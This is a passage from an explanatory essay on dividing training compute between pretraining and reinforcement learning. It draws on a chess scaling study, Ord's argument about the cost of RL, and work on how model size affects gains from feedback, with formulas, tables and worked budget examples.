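The ceiling also depended on the method. The program that generated answers and the program that updated the model computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Computing the final layer at higher precision reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the loss function also changed the ceiling, while the order of the problems and several other popular adjustments mostly affected how fast the model learned. Some methods that were ahead at small budgets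 fell behind at larger ones. A plateau can therefore come from a fault in the training program, even when the model still has plenty to learn from feedback.

### Pretraining and feedback in one formula

These curves assume a fixed pretrained model, so a developer can't use them to decide how long to pretrain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the chess study mentioned earlier, varied both pretraining and post-training. Chess suits this kind of study because small models can learn it, the supply of human games is huge, and a program can check every move.

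The team pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in online chess games, with four tokens for each move. They then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 33,000 puzzles. Each example listed several possible continuations, written only as chess moves, and ended with the best one. Finally, they trained the models on about 62,000 puzzles using reinforcement learning with GRPO, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The team did this for 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

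One formula describes the results:

$$R = f\big(L(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\mathrm{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

*R* is pass@1 on medium-difficulty puzzles, *N* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference point of $10^{20}$ FLOPs. When $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ equals $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the bracket is zero and the predicted score is *f*.

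This score depends only on *L*, the loss on held-out human games at the end of pretraining. The fitted version is

$$f(L) = 0.0314 + 129.85\, e^{-12.85 L}$$

which is very steep. A fall in loss from 0.50 to 0.46 raises the predicted score from 24% to 38%. Loss also predicted the score better after a lot of reinforcement learning than after a little, so feedback did not wash out the differences between the base models.

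The function *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. It rose by about 1.7 points for every tenfold increase in the game text a model had trained on, and also rose with model size, though somewhat less. More text therefore improves the model that feedback starts from and increases the gain from feedback.

The straight line in log $C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ approximates the middle of the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues describe. Most of the chess runs ended before approaching a ceiling, so the formula can't be used to predict what happens near one.

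### Comparing splits of one budget

Suppose a developer has $10^{20}$ FLOPs for a 680-million-parameter chess model. Pretraining uses about 6 × *N* × *T* FLOPs, and the rest go to reinforcement learning (SFT uses little enough compute to ignore). The table below uses the fitted *f*, the fitted rate at which chess loss falls with more text, and the 1.7-point effect of text on *g*. The other inputs are invented: a starting loss of 0.456 after 18 billion tokens, of which limited text accounts for 0.016, and a gain of 4.3 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The gain was chosen so that the best split is near the one the team found for this model size.

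| Share for RL | Pretraining tokens | Loss | Score at $10^{20}$ FLOPs of RL | Adjustment for actual RL | Predicted pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 billion | 0.454 | 41.2% | −4.5 | 36.7% |
| 30% | 17 billion | 0.457 | 39.9% | −2.2 | 37.7% |
| 60% | 10 billion | 0.464 | 36.5% | −0.9 | 35.6% |

Raising reinforcement learning's share of compute from 10% to 30% loses 1.3 points through the weaker base model but gains 2.3 through feedback. It triples the compute for reinforcement learning while removing less than a quarter of the text, so a small share is worth enlarging. Raising the share from 30% to 60% only doubles the compute for reinforcement learning and removes more than two-fifths of the remaining text, so the developer loses more than they gain.

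The team repeated this calculation for a range of budgets and model sizes. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model does. In the actual runs with the 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The best number of pretraining tokens was close to the usual optimum for the compute left after setting aside the reinforcement learning share.

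The share rises because pretraining runs into diminishing returns first. pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*, a page on which the team released its models, gives their scores after SFT and before any reinforcement learning:

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.53 billion | 3.0% | 21.4% |
| 20 million | 5.3 billion | 7.0% | 37.3% |
| 20 million | 53 billion | 10.6% | 49.8% |
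| 680 million | 0.64 billion | 18.1% | 55.2% |
| 680 million | 6.4 billion | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| 680 million | 48 billion | 43.4% | 81.4% |

For the larger model, increasing the text tenfold added almost 19 points to pass@1, and increasing it another 7.5 times added less than 7. A developer using as much text as the bottom row of the table therefore gives up much less by moving compute to feedback.

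These shares are rough. The team's predicted scores were off by about 2 points when it held out single runs, and by about 5 when it predicted all of the largest model's runs from those of smaller models. The best and worst splits in the worked example differ by only 2 points. The team also found that reward was nearly flat around the best split, so the exact percentage matters little, though the upward trend was robust. Extra text lowers loss much faster in chess than in ordinary language, which is another reason not to apply the 20% or 28% figure to a chatbot.

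### One attempt or sixteen

The best split depends on how many attempts the user allows. Reinforcement learning consistently raised pass@1, but for the larger models pass@16 barely changed and sometimes fell slightly. Additional pretraining often improved pass@16 more. A developer whose users can check sixteen answers automatically should therefore pretrain for longer than one whose users will read a single answer.

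Chess let the team see why, because they could calculate the probability the model gave to every legal move in a position. They averaged this probability over 128 samples of the model's reasoning and tracked it through training. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from under 5% into the top three. It also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured, and did so more often on harder puzzles.

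On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves. Reinforcement learning then made the right move the most likely, but another wrong move kept a large share. On other puzzles, a wrong move becomes the most likely, and sixteen attempts are then likely to repeat the same mistake. These losses can offset the gains elsewhere and leave the average pass@16 unchanged.

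This complicates the view that reinforcement learning only selects among existing skills. If it had strengthened every preference by the same factor, a single number would convert the old probabilities into the new ones, but by the end of the run the best such number explained only 56% of the variation. Yet someone sampling the earlier model a hundred times would almost certainly have seen a move with a 4% chance, so that move was never absent. Reasoning also improved more in breadth than in depth, as the models considered more and better candidate moves but rarely worked out a long line correctly.

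The team also tested the pattern on a language model of about a billion parameters. They saved 14 versions at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, mostly on mathematical text, and gave each the same SFT and the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. As in chess, versions with a lower loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and versions that had seen more text improved faster. The experiment confirms both terms of the formula, but only for one model size and in the favourable case where the pretraining text is mostly mathematics. It doesn't establish the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning for language models.

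### Is reinforcement learning too expensive to scale?

Ord comes close to answering yes for commercial models. Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its score on the AIME competition. One plots the score against inference compute (the compute a model uses while answering), and the other plots it against the compute used for reinforcement learning. Both charts show a nearly straight rise on a logarithmic scale, but the line for reinforcement learning is half as steep.

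Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates that 100 times as much training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute. Matching a given increase in inference compute takes the square of that increase in reinforcement learning compute, so matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

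The poor rate of return on reinforcement learning didn't matter much while it was a tiny part of the budget. Suppose a developer spends 100 units on pretraining, 10 on reinforcement learning, and 150 on answering users' questions. By Ord's estimate, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves the model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens per answer. The extra reinforcement learning adds 90 units and the longer answers add 300, so the developer should choose reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes 100 units, another tenfold increase adds 900, and longer answers become cheaper.

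In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute. In the November version, he allowed for a hundredfold increase. Reasoning models have improved greatly since then, but that alone doesn't test his estimate, because developers have also changed their base models, methods and answer lengths.

The argument's main weakness is that it rests on so few curves. Ord's slopes for reinforcement learning come from one company's results on one competition, and the conversion to pretraining comes from different kinds of experiment. The curves also describe particular methods, and Khatri and colleagues found that methods differ in how quickly performance improves and where it levels off. In the chess results, the return on reinforcement learning rose with pretraining, so no single exchange rate between the two would have fitted every model.

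The benefits of inference and reinforcement learning also depend on each other. Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with its reasoning successor, Sonnet 3.7, and finds that training improved the score a little at the same answer length. Most of the gain came from the ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. Letting the older model write for longer would not have produced that improvement.

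### The information in a reward

Ord also argues that we should expect poor returns from reinforcement learning because it gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction does.

A right-or-wrong reward conveys at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, the average is 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. If the model writes 10,000 tokens before it gets its reward, even the one-bit maximum comes to only 0.0001 bits per token.

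The Chinchilla scaling law predicts a pretraining loss of 1.94 nats per token for Chinchilla itself, which equals about 2.8 bits of information per token. Pretraining takes 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, while reinforcement learning takes 8, 2 to generate the token and 6 to learn from it. (A KL penalty adds another 2.) If reinforcement learning yields one bit per answer and each answer is 10,000 tokens long, pretraining supplies about 37,000 times as much information per FLOP. With answers of 1,000 tokens the ratio falls to about 3,700, so reinforcement learning compares less favorably the longer a model reasons.

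But some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information a model gets from a web page is which surname or adjective the author happened to choose, which won't help it with a proof. The single bit from a checker is about the skill the developer wants to improve. The number of bits limits how much a model can learn from its rewards, but it doesn't show how much a given bit improves the answers.

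*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) provides a partial test, again in chess. The researchers used a network trained on chess to grade the quality of each move, which gives far more information than only marking moves right or wrong. These graded rewards often worked better, but every model still levelled off far below expert strength. Further experiments suggested that the models lacked chess knowledge from their pretraining text, and the graded rewards didn't make up for it.

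### What a bad exchange rate means for the split

Ord's figures imply that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining takes a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning, which amounts to raising the pretraining factor to the third power. Some replies to Ord put the penalty lower. One guess is that the true power lies between 1.5 and 2, in which case the matching increase in reinforcement learning would be 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The disagreement has little effect on how to divide a budget.

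Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining raises quality by *a* points, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises it by *b*. The next FLOP is then worth an amount proportional to $a/C_{\mathrm{pre}}$ in pretraining and $b/C_{\mathrm{RL}}$ in reinforcement learning. At the best split these are equal, since otherwise the developer could gain by moving compute from one to the other. The share for reinforcement learning is therefore

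$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{RL}}}{C_{\mathrm{pre}} + C_{\mathrm{RL}}} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

On Ord's figures *b* is a third of *a*, and the best share is 25%. A power of 2 gives 33%, and a power of 1.5 gives 40%. The table shows how much larger the whole budget would have to be to make up for choosing a different share:

| Share for RL | Extra budget needed if the power is 3 | Extra budget needed if the power is 1.5 |
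|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 224% |
| 5% | 25% | 74% |
| 25% | none | 6% |
| 50% | 14% | 2% |

Even on Ord's pessimistic estimate, R1-Zero's share was too small, and an equal division like Grok 4's would waste only a little. Reinforcement learning can be a very inefficient way to achieve a large improvement by itself and still be worth a quarter of the compute, because the first part of any budget brings the most improvement. The chess study found a similar share from different evidence, though the share rose in the chess runs and stays constant in this simple model.

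The calculation assumes that both stages give steady returns and can teach the same skill. Two other replies to Ord describe cases where these assumptions fail. Text will eventually run short, and a developer who can only repeat old text gets less from pretraining than *a*. Reinforcement learning can also teach tasks that people seldom write down step by step, such as operating a particular piece of software, and more pretraining is a poor substitute for that training. Both cases would raise reinforcement learning's share of the budget above 25%. The share would fall again as the developer approached the ceiling of the S-curve, until they found new problems or a better method.

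### Do larger models gain more or less?

A developer must also decide how large a model to train, and the evidence on whether larger models gain more from feedback seems to conflict. Hou and colleagues found that larger policy models gained less from RLHF with a fixed reward model. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that larger models learn more efficiently from verifiable rewards.

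Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. With *L* for the share of test problems that a model fails, they fitted

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here *E*(*N*) reflects the starting point of a model of size *N*, and *k*(*N*) is its learning efficiency. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the failures by $10^{-k}$. Efficiency rises with size towards a limit, $K_{\max}$, and reaches half of it at size $N_0$. The gains in efficiency from size were shrinking beyond 32 billion parameters. At small budgets the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one, since it could take more training steps for the same compute. The same formula fitted Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

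Part of the conflict comes from the units. Tan and colleagues measured the proportion of failures that training removes, while Hou and colleagues counted points. Take a small model that fails 70% of problems and has a *k* of 0.05, and a large one that fails 30% and has a *k* of 0.1. Ten times as much compute lowers the small model's failures to 62.4%, a gain of 7.6 points, and the large model's to 23.8%, a gain of 6.2 points. The large model learns twice as efficiently and gains less. (These numbers are invented.)

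The source of the reward probably explains more. A program that checks the final answer is just as reliable for a strong model as for a weak one. A reward model is trained on a limited set of examples, and a stronger policy will sooner produce answers whose remaining faults the reward model can't detect. Hou and colleagues saw the gains shrink even with their largest reward model, so a bigger one isn't a complete remedy. Both findings can be true, and together they favour spending on checkable problems when the policy is large and on better judgments where answers can't be checked.

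Checkable problems can also be reused many times. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and shrank the set of problems, so the model saw each one more often. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, while 100 caused overfitting. Repeating ordinary text or preference comparisons helps much less. A likely reason is that the model writes a new answer and gets a new reward each time it returns to a problem, while a repeated page contains the same words.

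However, training on a small set of problems improves a model only in a narrow range of tasks. Training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests, from school exercises to AIME, but barely improved programming or science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A developer who wants gains in all of these areas needs training problems from each.

Compute for reinforcement learning must also be divided between trying more problems and trying each problem more times. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends more problems when the budget allows only a few training steps, and more attempts at each problem as the number of steps grows. The best number of attempts levels off at a point that depends on the model, the size of the problem set and its difficulty. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the compute for evaluating answers as part of the same budget.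 This compute is negligible when a program checks an answer by comparing two numbers, but a large reward model that reasons about every answer could use a good deal of the budget.

### When people supply the feedback

The measured shares all come from training with verifiable rewards, so they don't show how much of a budget should go to human preferences. To decide that, a developer has to weigh GPU-hours against annotators' time.

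Figures from Khatri and colleagues imply that pretraining R1-Zero's base model took about 2.67 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.3 million at $2 an hour. For the price of a $500,000 annotation contract, a developer could buy about 9% more pretraining. By the corrected Chinchilla law, 9% more text shrinks the data term by about 3%, which no user would notice. The contract is clearly the better purchase for a developer with no preference data yet, because people strongly preferred InstructGPT to a far larger model trained without feedback.

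The tenth contract is harder to justify because ten contracts cost almost as much as pretraining the model again. By the law of Aouad and colleagues, doubling an already large set of comparisons raises the best achievable quality by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. At that point, more careful labels or prompts chosen from real conversations may be worth more than another batch of similar comparisons.

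It is also uncertain whether extra pretraining would make human feedback work faster, as it did with checked answers in chess. The closest evidence suggests it might not, but it comes from experiments that varied the size of the policy rather than the amount of text. Using simulated preferences, Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy gained less than a smaller one from the same reward model. Hou and colleagues found the same with partly human labels.

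A developer could measure the gains from more text and more feedback by saving the model at two points in pretraining and collecting new human comparisons of each version's answers. The developer would then train one copy of each version with half of its comparisons and another copy with all of them, and ask people to compare the four resulting models. Test scores and reward-model scores can't replace those final judgments, because the developer needs one measure that counts both a fact learned from text and an explanation improved by feedback.
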